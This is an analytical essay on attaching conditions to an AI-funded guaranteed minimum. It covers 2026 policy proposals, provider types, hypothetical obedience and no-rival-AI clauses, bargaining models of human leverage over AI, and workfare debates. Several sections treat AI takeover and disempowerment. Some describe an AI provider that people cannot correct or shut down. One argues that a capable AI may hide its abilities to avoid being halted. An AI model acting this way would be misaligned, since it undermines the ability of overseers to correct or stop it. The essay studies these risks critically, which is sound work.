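# Conditions on a guaranteed minimum provided by AI, and the risk that welfare becomes leverage

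## What would it mean to attach conditions to a guaranteed minimum?

A guaranteed minimum is a promise that everybody will have enough to live on, whether as money or directly as food, housing, energy and medical care. Many countries already provide something close to it through social assistance, usually on the condition that claimants show they are poor, ill or looking for a job. Supporters of a basic income want to remove most of these conditions. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international charity, defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. This definition appears beside BIEN's news items, including Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

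A condition is anything a person must do, or avoid doing, to keep receiving the supply. A sanction reduces or stops the supply to someone who has broken a condition.

AI has revived interest in a guaranteed minimum because most households live on wages. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes the worry that if automation weakens the link between jobs and income, households will spend less and businesses will lose customers, even as the economy becomes able to produce more. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, observes in its Economic Policy Framework that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. As income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, the tax system therefore captures a shrinking share of the economy just as more people need support. A replacement for wages would have to draw on the revenue of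 the AI economy, and somebody could then start or stop the payments.

### The proposals of 2026

The heads of three companies that develop AI put forward versions of a guaranteed minimum in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently lowers demand for labour, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Sam Altman of OpenAI now prefers public ownership to cash alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, he has proposed that every leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Elon Musk of SpaceX called in April for a "universal high income" paid by federal check, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

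None of these statements specifies which body could stop paying a particular person, or on what grounds. Fortune (2026) describes Musk's high income as unconditional and adds that he has said little else about it. Amodei's essay covers where the money would come from but not how anyone might lose it. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes OpenAI's plan for a Public Wealth Fund at length. The quoted passages promise a stake to "every citizen" and don't mention withdrawing it. These omissions don't show a hidden intention, and OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls the company's suggestions "intentionally early and exploratory". Still, a universal promise with no rule about withdrawal leaves somebody else to write that rule later.

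Anthropic's framework is more specific and includes conditions. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic proposes that the government make monthly payments to displaced workers who have used up their unemployment insurance and to new entrants to the labour market who have found no job after a period of "documented search". People who took jobs in shortage fields such as elder care, education or public safety would receive more. If unemployment rose beyond any historical peak, Anthropic favours benefits that converge on a common floor, and it lists a basic income only as a candidate for research. It also warns that some of its earlier measures could do harm if demand for labour stayed low, because they tie income more tightly to employment when that tie may need loosening.

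Under the framework, temporary support also ends as the labour market recovers. A payment that stops for everyone because unemployment has fallen is not a sanction, since nobody has broken a rule. A person who loses it may be just as hungry as someone who was sanctioned, but she could not have kept it by behaving differently, so nobody can use the threat of losing it to influence what she does.

### Who the provider is

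The provider is whoever can start or stop the supply, which may not be the party that makes the payments. Under Musk's plan the Treasury would pay, but automated firms would make the goods that people bought with the money, so either could cut a household off. The problem is greater with Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", which Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes as access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment. Unless the law prevented it, the data centre's operator could suspend a person's account even if the state had promised them access.

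If the provider is a state that depends on AI revenue, recipients have the protections that citizens have against any government. They can vote it out, and they can ask a court whether a condition violates their rights. There is a good deal of law on these limits to public power. But the source of the revenue matters. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would have the government acquire half of the voting shares in major AI companies and pay annual dividends to Americans, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. The same government would regulate the companies, vote their shares and depend on their profits to pay its people. The 5% stake in OpenAI that Altman floated would create a much weaker dependence. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake is worth about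 $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each US resident. That is the value of the holding, not a yearly income, and nobody could live on it even if several other companies contributed as much.

States can also stop paying for reasons unrelated to the recipients' conduct. In *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across all mental tasks), Lermen (2025) points out that one of Musk's first moves in government was to defund foreign aid programmes, including one that provides HIV treatment. Officials later reversed some of the cuts. Lermen takes the episode as a reason to distrust promises of a high income. The cuts are fairly weak evidence about what a state would do to its own citizens, because the patients abroad had no vote in American elections. But they do show that people cannot rely on a benefit if they have no means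 of holding the provider to it.

If the provider is a company, recipients have different legal protections, because constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, not businesses. Private firms can generally choose their customers, write their own terms of service and close accounts. Recipients would have to rely on contract law, competition law or rules like those that stop a water utility from disconnecting a house at will. A company also has a commercial motive to keep competitors out. In a discussion of seizures of power, Amodei, who runs an AI company, writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and recalls that the East India Company took on some of the character of a state. His proposals for income support, earlier in the same essay, include no similar check on whoever makes the payments.

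The remaining possibility, and the most speculative, is that an AI system is itself the provider. This would be true only if the AI controlled farms, power stations and clinics, or the software that runs them, and no human institution could make it resume a supply it had stopped. If an AI runs a benefits office but officials can overrule it, the state is still the provider. Recipients could not vote out an AI provider, and a court order would have no force unless the AI chose to comply. A condition would then be a term in a bargain between two parties with no authority above them, and people would have to ask whether the AI could bind itself to keep its side. They would also give up more by promising the AI never to shut it down than by making the same promise to a government, since shutting it down may be the only way to correct it.

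### Four kinds of condition

Some conditions require recipients to prove they are eligible or to do something useful. Others require them to obey the provider or to give up the alternatives they might otherwise turn to.

To compare the four, suppose a single provider supplies food, housing, energy and medical care to everyone in a country. Few people can earn a living any more, and nobody else offers a comparable supply. The provider's terms have four clauses, and anyone who breaks one loses the whole supply. None of the people or companies named above has proposed such terms.

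| Clause | What the recipient must do | Conduct that would stop the supply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Register, and prove need every year | A man with no fixed address misses the renewal date |
| B | Do twenty hours a week of assigned activities | A woman skips her shifts to nurse her father |
| C | Obey the provider, and never try to stop or replace it | Residents campaign for another operator to take over |
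| D | Not build or fund a rival AI | A town pools its savings to train a system of its own |

Clause A determines who receives the supply. BIEN's definition rules out the proof of need but allows registration, which even a universal payment needs to prevent people from collecting twice. Clause B is a form of workfare, which is welfare paid only to people who work, train or look for work as instructed. BIEN's definition rules it out. Anthropic's "documented search" is a similar condition, although it requires much less than twenty hours of assigned activity. BIEN names only the means test and the work requirement as exclusions, which reflects what people have argued about for most of the history of welfare, but Clauses C and D violate the idea of an unconditional payment just as clearly.

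Under clauses A and B, a recipient can know in advance that she has to fill in the form and turn up for the shift. Clause C is open-ended because the provider can decide next year what counts as obedience. Clause D reaches well beyond the very few people who will ever build an AI, because the word "fund" could cover subscribing to a foreign service or voting in a town meeting to spend public money on one.

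The clauses also differ in whose interest they serve. If people cheat on clause A, the programme loses money, and if they ignore clause B, some work goes undone. Clauses C and D protect the provider's own position, and would do so even if the supply cost it nothing. But what a clause requires in practice matters more than its heading, because clauses A and B can also be used to protect the provider. A register of need is also a list of everyone who depends on the provider, with their addresses, and "assigned activities" could include reporting on neighbours who support a rival.

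### Conditions and general laws

Every society forbids some of the conduct that a provider might want to prevent. Blowing up a power station is a crime, whoever owns it, and nobody thinks that this law turns electricity into an instrument of control. A law of this kind differs from a condition in how it is enforced. The state has to prove its case against a saboteur before it imprisons him, and in prison he still gets meals and medical treatment. Under clause C, the provider stops his food, and his children may lose theirs too if the supply goes to the household.

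A provider can also cut the supply first and leave the recipient to appeal while he goes without, whereas a defendant normally keeps what he has until a court convicts him. And a condition can cover lawful conduct. The residents in the example who campaign for another operator have broken no law, and a law against their campaign would be hard to defend in a democracy.

The same contrast applies to clause D. Amodei proposes that third parties test powerful AI models for four named dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government be able to block the release of a model that fails, with safeguards against political favouritism. This would restrict who may build what, perhaps severely, but a developer who failed the test would lose permission to release a model and would still have food. One can therefore consistently support such a law and reject clause D.

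A legislature could pass a law that punished people by taking away their guaranteed minimum. That law would count here as a condition on the minimum, because of its penalty.

### Leverage, exit and the baseline

Leverage is the ability to get one's way by withholding something another party needs or by making that party worse off. Either party can have it. In January 2026, Amodei appealed to the public's leverage when he told billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). Workers have leverage because employers need their labour, which is why Lermen doubts that people whose labour nobody needs could count on being paid.

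An exit option is a tolerable way to live without the provider. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a public campaign for a permanent income floor, argues that unconditional income gives people "exit power" and the freedom to say no. This is a good argument about employers, since someone with a secure income can leave a bad job, but it does not apply to the party that pays the income. A person who lives on the guaranteed minimum cannot leave the provider unless she has savings, land, a wage, a second supplier or some capital of her own. Several of the redistribution proposals that Ho (2026) sorts in *Controlling the capital after AGI* aim to give people such capital.

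Whether a proposal makes somebody better or worse off depends on the baseline, which is the situation it is compared with. Suppose a household earned goods worth 100 a week before automation and can now earn only 10. The provider supplies goods worth 120 a week, but the household must give up its remaining paid work to do the assigned activities, and it considers the other burdens of the four clauses equal to a loss of 30. It ends up with the equivalent of 90. That is 80 more than it would have after automation with no supply, 10 less than it had when it lived on its old wages, and 40 less than it would have if the supply were unconditional, since it could then keep its paid work and have 130. A provider that had itself automated the household's work would naturally prefer the first comparison, the only one in which the household gains.

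## Why would a provider set conditions, and what would give it the power to?

A provider will describe its terms favorably, but it can impose them only on people who have little to bargain with. For most of the history of the welfare state, people's bargaining power came from their work.

### Labour as leverage

When workers strike, their employer loses output and the government loses tax revenue, so both have a reason to make concessions. In the 1970s and 1980s, Walter Korpi, Gøsta Esping-Andersen and other scholars used this kind of power to explain the welfare state. They argued that some countries share income more equally than others largely because their workers organised stronger unions and left-wing parties.

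*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from unions to whole populations. States have needed their citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and fight. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needed human police, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states responsive. AI could remove each kind of dependence, since firms could replace strikers, governments could tax AI profits instead of wages, and machines could do much of the policing. Redistribution would not restore citizens' power, they argue, because the state gains economic leverage over citizens who live on its payments and no longer fund it.

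According to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. The paper compares an automated economy to a rentier state, which lives on oil or minerals and has little need to tax its people. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. If other governments came to depend on AI companies about as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, they would lose much of their financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy.

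Bryson (2025) argues in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* that people are more secure when others depend on them, and that those who live on a basic income outside the economy become expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants". She would prefer a higher minimum wage, but that protects people only while employers still want to hire them.

The record of oil states supports part of this argument. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) exaggerates in saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year, but its infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

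Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear, arguing that oil-rich rulers provide broad welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. In their cross-country comparison, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that faced such a threat than in those that did not, over the 15 years after the threat began. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements should not have the same effect, because better welfare seldom satisfies people who want their own state. Eibl and Hertog also expect threatened rulers to prefer welfare to representative institutions, since oil money lets them hand out benefits while keeping control of policy. People under such rulers may get decent welfare but have no say over its terms.

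### People whose labour is not in demand

Rich countries already support millions of people whose labour nobody is asking for, including pensioners and many disabled people. If governments looked after only those who were useful to them, it would be hard to explain why these payments are so large and have lasted so long. Norway is also hard for the pessimists to explain. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per resident in its national fund. Drago and Laine accept the example but point out that Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. They also attribute the state's growing concern for its people partly to the moral changes that followed the Enlightenment and to growing wealth. AI should add to that wealth.

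So there is good reason to doubt that automation would necessarily lead a democracy to abandon its people. But pensioners don't depend only on taxpayers' goodwill. They vote, most of them paid in while they worked, and the workers who now pay for them expect to be old one day. Many also have children whose labour employers need. Full automation would leave the votes and the goodwill but remove much of the rest, and no country has yet tested how long those two alone would protect people.

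### A model of the bargain

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models mathematically what people could still bargain with. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI keeping the rest. The AI only has to act as if it had goals; it need not have feelings or formally negotiate. If AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it, so the model also fits a company or a state.

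The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. The payoff is zero when people have nothing, rises quickly with the first resources they receive, and then levels off towards 1. Before AI, humans hold all the resources and s is 1, so the payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s. If s is 10, a tenth of the resources gives people the same payoff as all of them did before, because sx is again 1.

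Four other quantities determine what share they can get. The last column gives the values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help | 1 |
| γ | The cost humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output | 0.15, then 0.05 |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails | 0.9 |
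| α | The AI's care: the weight it puts on the human payoff as against its own goals | 0 |

The pre-AI payoff, 0.632, describes how well people lived before AI arrived. The disagreement point, (1 − δ) × 0.632, is what they would have now if the talks broke down. It can be far lower than the pre-AI payoff because the farms and jobs that people used to live on may be gone. The household in the earlier example once earned 100 a week and could now earn only 10 without the provider. It may be angry about the income it lost, but the 10 determines what it will accept, because bargaining guarantees each side no more than its disagreement point.

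An AI that does not care about people will give them less than 1 − θ + γ, where 1 − θ is what it would lose without their help and γ is what they could destroy or obstruct. If s is 10 and γ is zero, a share can leave both sides better off only while the AI relies on human help for more than a tenth of its output. Even then, people may not get that share, because they may compete with one another as workers without a union do. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same help, they undercut one another until each receives only its disagreement payoff.

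Whoever controls something that an AI cannot get elsewhere therefore has leverage over it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite, the elite stays above its pre-AI payoff until the AI's independence passes 0.92. When independence is only 0.5, everyone else needs the AI's care to be 0.81 to stay above their own pre-AI payoff. This gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, but both assumptions are plausible for people who live on a guaranteed minimum.

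### What a no-rebellion clause could change

Suppose the AI no longer needs people and does not care about them, so θ is 1 and α is 0. It keeps 1 − x of its maximum output if it gives them a share x, and 1 − γ if bargaining fails, so it will agree to give them any share up to γ.

With δ at 0.9, people would get a payoff of 0.063 if they refused a deal. A share x would give them the same payoff when 1 − e^(−10x) = 0.063, so x = 0.0065. They would accept any share larger than that, although 0.0065 is only about a fifteenth of the share they need to live as well as before.

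When γ is 0.15, the two sides could agree on any share between 0.0065 and 0.15, and a share of at least 0.10 would restore people's pre-AI payoff. Now suppose the provider insists on clause C, under which people must obey the provider and never try to stop or replace it, and that this lowers γ to 0.05. The range shrinks to between 0.0065 and 0.05, so no share that the AI would accept can restore the pre-AI payoff.

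| | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share the AI accepts | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Human payoff at that share | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Share if bargaining power is equal | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Human payoff at that share | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The last two rows apply the Nash bargaining solution, which Mohseni uses to choose a point within the range. With equal bargaining power, it selects the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. People then fall short of 0.632 even before they sign clause C. Leverage (γ) of 0.15 makes a good outcome possible but not likely, because people would reach 0.632 only if the AI had less than about a quarter of the total bargaining power, which here stands for advantages such as patience and speed.

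These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured γ or δ for a real provider. Mohseni does not discuss a no-rebellion clause, and applying the model to clause C assumes that the clause weakens people. A signature alone would not do so, since hungry people can break a promise. But a provider could cut off anyone who organised a protest or kept a means of shutting the system down, and people would then lose the ability to resist before ever using it.

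The result is also sensitive to s. If AI made resources thirty times as productive in human hands, people would need a share of only 0.033, which the AI would accept even with γ at 0.05. Mohseni agrees that growth makes it possible to satisfy people with a small share of resources, but replies that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to do so. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

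### Why clauses C and D matter most to the provider

Clause C reduces γ, the harm people can inflict. Clause D, which forbids people to build or fund a rival AI, mainly affects δ, the amount they lose if the supply stops. If enough towns trained their own systems to lower δ from 0.9 to 0.3, people would have a fallback payoff of 0.44 and would refuse any share below 0.058, nine times the earlier minimum. A provider that wants to give as little as possible therefore has a strong reason to prevent this.

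Mohseni finds that when several AIs compete to work with humans, they bid up the human share only to 1 − θ, which is zero once the AIs need no human help. A rival run by another indifferent company would therefore help people little, but a rival that people controlled themselves would give them an exit option.

Clauses A and B are less useful to a provider in this position. Proof of need reduces the number of people it supplies, and assigned work benefits it only if it can still use human labour. The other two clauses remove the leverage people still have once their labour has lost its value.

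A provider that pays very little may want clause C most of all. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, whereas a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it best. If a guaranteed minimum worked the same way, a provider worried about revolt could either pay more or forbid rebellion, and forbidding it would usually look cheaper.

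### Care, fear or someone else's command

If θ is 1 and both γ and α are zero, the AI loses output on every unit it gives away and gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to supply anyone. It also has no reason to write clause C, because people could do nothing to it. A provider that demands obedience presumably still fears some disruption, or cares about people and wants to protect the supply from saboteurs, or has orders to keep the supply running.

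Once a provider doesn't need people, its guarantee will last only if it cares about them, it fears them, or someone else can command it to pay, and each of these could stop being true.

Rulers' fear of opposition has produced real benefits for people in Oman and elsewhere, but researchers disagree about how long such benefits last. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to persist once they exist, partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. Drago and Laine think that a regime could return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would let it defeat an uprising. These views can be reconciled, because rulers who keep paying for fear that cuts might revive the opposition could stop once the opposition could no longer organise.

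The amount of care required depends on how capable the AI is. For an AI that needs no human help and has all the bargaining power, Mohseni derives a required α of κ/(κ + m), where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and m is how much people gain from a little more resources at the share that restores their pre-AI payoff. With s at 10, m is about 3.7, and the required α is 0.73 if κ is 10, 0.96 if κ is 100 and 0.996 if κ is 1,000. The individual figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so only the trend towards 1 is meaningful. The trend also assumes that the AI's appetite for resources has no limit. An AI or human owner with a limited appetite would need to care much less.

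A court or government order could make the provider pay regardless of its motives, but only if someone can enforce it. People would then depend on whether another AI cares about them, if an AI is the enforcer, or on how they are treated by the officials who control the machines.

### The case that an independent AI would leave people alone

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal rights so that they can pursue their goals openly through trade. In the comments, Barnett argues that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. As humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but achieves less. He notes that few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, though they might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

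Barnett also expects AIs to develop norms that protect less capable agents. People protect the elderly partly because they will be old themselves, and today's AIs may likewise expect better systems to overtake them. He thinks humans could secure a "comfortable retirement" even if things went less than ideally, though he acknowledges he has not fully defended this view. A commenter objected that people would have less and less to offer, so such bargains would turn into extortion on ever worse terms. Barnett replied that AI would create enough new value to leave humans better off than if AI had never existed.

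Mohseni accepts part of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans have, δ is zero and people keep their old standard of living. But δ can be above zero without a war, since an AI might outbid people for land and energy.

Hunter-gatherers feed themselves, so others can leave them alone without starving them. Someone who lives on a guaranteed minimum and gets all her food from a provider could die if it lost interest in her. Barnett gives a good reason to expect less violence from an independent AI, but a much weaker one to expect it to keep delivering meals. His norm of protecting weaker agents comes closer to explaining why it would. However, an indifferent AI would follow that norm only if other AIs punished those that did not, and people would then be relying on fear or command again.

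Mohseni considers people who value both consumption and the ability to correct the AI. Even an AI with limited goals will then accept correction only if it cares about these people to some degree, and it must care more when correction is more likely to work. Under Clause C, the AI would not have to accept correction at all.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Even if the provider and the public agree on a generous share, the provider may be unable to credibly promise to keep paying it. Mohseni draws here on a theory of war associated with James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006). In that theory, a party whose power is rising cannot credibly commit to today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. The weaker side can foresee this and may prefer to act while it still can.

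For example, suppose the AI could produce 100 units, people could destroy 15 of them, and the agreement gives people 12% of the resources. The AI does better by keeping the agreement, because it gives up 12 units instead of losing 15 in a conflict. Suppose the AI could later produce 300 units, while people could still destroy only 15. Keeping the agreement would now mean giving up 36 units, so an indifferent provider would break it, or offer less than 5% and expect people to accept. Growth alone has reduced γ from 0.15 to 0.05, even though no one signed clause C.

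Mohseni's version has two periods, and humans can halt the development of more capable AI after the first. They do so if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first. This can be wasteful, because both sides may prefer some later division to a halt. If the AI could commit in advance to such a division, the wasteful halts would disappear.

Mohseni computes an example in which the AI becomes fifty times as capable between the periods. If the AI does not care about people, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the later situations considered. The share rises to 86% when its care is 0.8, and the halts disappear when care is above about 0.995. Moderate care makes the problem worse because it improves the first agreement, which gives people more to lose by continuing. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

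People would also need to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI is better off hiding its ability, provided that it loses little by hiding and usually succeeds. According to Mohseni, this holds even for an AI that cares about people, so hiding its ability does not prove that an AI has bad intentions.

Clause C would make the commitment problem much worse. While people can still stop or replace the provider, it risks losing everything if it breaks its word. Once they have given up that power, they have to rely on the provider to care about them or on an outside enforcer. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt it, although the arrangement would have to keep binding an AI that may later be able to outthink its enforcers. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass taxes on AI use before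 they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

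## Do the arguments for workfare still hold when human work is not needed?

A provider that no longer needs human labour gains little from the twenty hours a week of assigned activities in clause B. Anyone who defends the clause therefore has to show that recipients owe the work to somebody, or that the work is good for them. Governments have relied on both claims. *Ethics, politics & mutual obligation* (Moss, 2002) describes how Australia, Britain and the United States replaced a system that required little of unemployed people with one that made their benefits depend on a growing list of duties.

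### The case for requiring work

Lawrence Mead, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for work requirements in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986). He argues that federal programmes since 1960 have coped badly with poverty because they gave people benefits without expecting anything back. In his view, citizens are equals when they carry the same obligations, including working, supporting a family and obeying the law, so excusing poor people from work treats them as less than full citizens. He also thinks enforcement benefits them, because many say they would like to work but regard a job as something to hope for, and a firm requirement gets them to act. Mead could argue this because he believed jobs were available, even if many were unpleasant and badly paid. In *Welfare Reform and Political Theory*, which he edited with Beem, he puts getting people into work ahead of any argument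 about whether society is just.

Gutmann and Thompson (1998) defend "fair workfare" in *Democracy and Disagreement*. They argue from mutual dependence that people who can work shouldn't live on the labour of others, but that those others must make work possible by ensuring that jobs and child care are available. A government that provides neither has no standing to enforce the duty to work.

Stuart White, a political theorist at Oxford, gives the most careful version of this argument in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). According to the Citizen's Income Trust's review of the book, his principle of "fair reciprocity" holds that people who enjoy a high minimum share of what society produces owe it a contribution in return. White limits this duty to societies whose institutions are sufficiently just in other respects.

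*Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) collects the main essays on both sides, including ones by White, John Rawls, Philippe Van Parijs, Elizabeth Anderson, Brian Barry and Gijs Van Donselaar. In his 1997 essay, White argues that a person who takes the minimum must do her share of useful work, measured in hours, but need not contribute as much as she receives. People who are less able to produce owe fewer hours. In his view, someone who could do this work but refuses, and takes the minimum anyway, exploits those who work. Rawls reaches a similar result by counting leisure as a good. A man who surfs all day has eight more hours of leisure than a worker, and Rawls treats those hours as equal in value to the income of the worst-off workers, so the surfer has no further claim on public funds.

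### The surfer's defence

Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, replied to Rawls in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991). He argued that everyone has an equal claim to land, because nobody made it, and to what earlier generations left behind, because nobody alive earned it. A person who wants to farm more than her share should therefore pay those who use less. He recognized that this approach would not raise much money. He estimated gifts and bequests at 10 to 15% of national income, and a tax on them could not sustainably raise even that much.

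Van Parijs therefore adds jobs to the list of assets. Suppose a job pays 100 a day, and an unemployed person with the same skills would gladly do it for 70. The worker receives the extra 30 a day for having got the job first. Van Parijs calls this an employment rent, and would tax such rents and share them among everyone. On this account, the surfer who lives on a basic income is taking his share of the rents, or less, rather than living off other people's labour. People with attractive jobs, including Van Parijs, take more than their share.

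White accepts the argument about land. Natural resources existed before anyone cooperated, so a person can claim a share without having worked. He also accepts it for some inherited wealth. He imagines five people who arrive on an island and find machines made by an earlier group, all now dead. A newcomer who takes a fifth of the machines and does no work is not free-riding on anybody. But jobs and wealth that living people have produced exist only because people cooperate, so White would share those only among people willing to contribute. He thinks what remains for an unconditional income is too small to live on. Barry also rejects the claim about jobs, because he can't see why someone who never intends to take a job should be compensated for lacking one.

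Van Donselaar also attacks the argument about land. Suppose there are four plots, and Lazy wants to farm one and Crazy three. If each receives two, Crazy has to rent her third plot from Lazy, who never meant to use it. Van Donselaar calls this parasitism, because Crazy would be better off if Lazy didn't exist, while he profits from her wish to work.

Other critics question what counts as giving something back. Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, opposes an unconditional income because she thinks social insurance depends on people who can work being willing to support those who can't. But she also argues that reciprocity can't explain why the duty to work should fall only on people who receive means-tested benefits, or why looking after a child or a disabled relative shouldn't satisfy it. She would expect recipients to take paid work unless they can show good reason not to. Robert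 Goodin points out that workfare requires people to give something back at once and in labour, while most mutual obligations are more flexible about when and how. People give back to their parents by raising children of their own, and pay for their pensions decades before they draw them.

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has written on basic income since the 1990s, objects to the threat behind the work requirement. In *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2013), he argues that people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are in effect forced labourers. In *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, he also argues that if people who don't work don't eat, reciprocity requires that rule to apply to everyone, but people who own enough property are exempt.

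These disputes took place in economies that needed workers. A duty to work in return for support makes sense only under four conditions, all of which automation affects: the support costs other people something, they value the work, the recipient has a real chance to do it, and everyone began with a fair share.

### What the support costs other people

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a basic income as expensive and possibly harmful to productivity and labour supply, but also as something that may become necessary in some form if machines do nearly all the work. The worry about labour supply barely applies where AI does the work, because the economy then loses very little when people stop working.

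The cost may also shrink as a share of income. Widerquist and colleagues illustrate with a basic income of $6,000 a year. In a country with an average income of $30,000, this would take 20% of all income. If automation raised the average to $150,000, it would take 4%. The share would not fall that far if the payment rose with total output, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests, or if the government set it at half the median income, Barry's rule of thumb. But a country that pays more because it has grown richer can't justify requiring work by saying it is too poor to pay people who don't work.

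Public money could stay scarce in countries that have no AI companies to tax, and the paper repeats an argument that full automation would call for a global basic income. Twenty hours of assigned activities would not relieve the shortage in such a country unless somebody paid for the results.

On White's island, much of the reciprocity argument depends on the size of the inheritance. Suppose the machines on the island run themselves and produce 100 baskets of food a day. Two of the five newcomers choose to work and add five baskets each. The workers can fairly ask for something in return for those ten baskets, but the machines produced the other 100, about 91% of the food. An equal share of the machines' output is 20 baskets, so if a person needs ten, everyone can live on it. White rejected an adequate unconditional income partly because the exempt wealth was too small, and full automation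 could make it large enough.

The comparison isn't exact, since the people who built today's AI are alive. White could say that they are cooperating now and that reciprocity protects them. This is a good argument for letting them keep a reward, perhaps a large one, but it doesn't support clause B, because they would get nothing they want from another person's twenty hours. Their claim should also weaken as AI systems design their own successors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, doubt that the builders' claim was ever exclusive. They argue that every advanced technology grows out of a "global tree of knowledge" that many people built, and that everyone is entitled to benefit from it, including those who made no direct contribution.

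Van Donselaar's complaint also changes when machines do the work. Crazy resents paying Lazy because Crazy does the farming. An owner whose machines run themselves works no harder than the people who live on what the machines produce. She might still be better off if those people didn't exist, but unless she built the machines herself, they might also be better off if she didn't.

One version of the reciprocity argument holds up better. *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* (Lister, 2020) treats reciprocity as a limit on the duty to help. If I need only share with people who would share with me, then an unwilling person has no claim even on wealth that nobody alive produced. So someone who would let his neighbours starve if their positions were reversed could lose his claim in an automated economy too. But where nobody needs his work, all that matters is whether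 he is willing to help. Someone who skips pointless activities may still be willing to rescue his neighbours from a flood, and signing up to be called in an emergency would test that willingness at least as well as a weekly shift.

### Whether anybody wants the work

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an essay in which Altman predicts that "the price of labor will fall toward zero". It also quotes Amodei, who thinks comparative advantage will keep people useful for a while. Even if AI does everything better, it may make economic sense to leave people the tasks in which its lead is smallest, as long as there isn't enough AI to do everything. Amodei expects this to end once AI is cheap enough. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, Nieswandt examines the popular hope that machines will make much human work superfluous and pay for a basic income, but doubts that capitalism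 works that way. If she is right and employers still need people, the older arguments for workfare keep much of their force.

People can value work that pays little, as Anderson's point about care shows. A frail man may want his daughter at his bedside even if a machine could nurse him just as well. People may also still want human teachers, priests, referees and friends. But a provider can't assign most of this. An official could send a stranger to sit with the man, but he would still be without his daughter's company.

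Some necessary tasks might still require people, though. If a country needs 40 million hours of such work a week and has 20 million adults who can do it, White's principle would require two hours from each. Clause B would produce 400 million hours, nine-tenths of them useless. Under White's principle, everyone able to work would have to do their two hours, including those who own the machines. In practice it might be simpler to pay volunteers well, much as Anthropic proposes for shortage fields.

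White's principle also applies only to people who can contribute. He reduces the duty to contribute for people with what he calls productive handicaps, meaning limits in the person rather than in the market. But he reduces it because nobody can owe what they are unable to give, and that reason applies equally to a healthy person whose skills can all be supplied by a machine for free.

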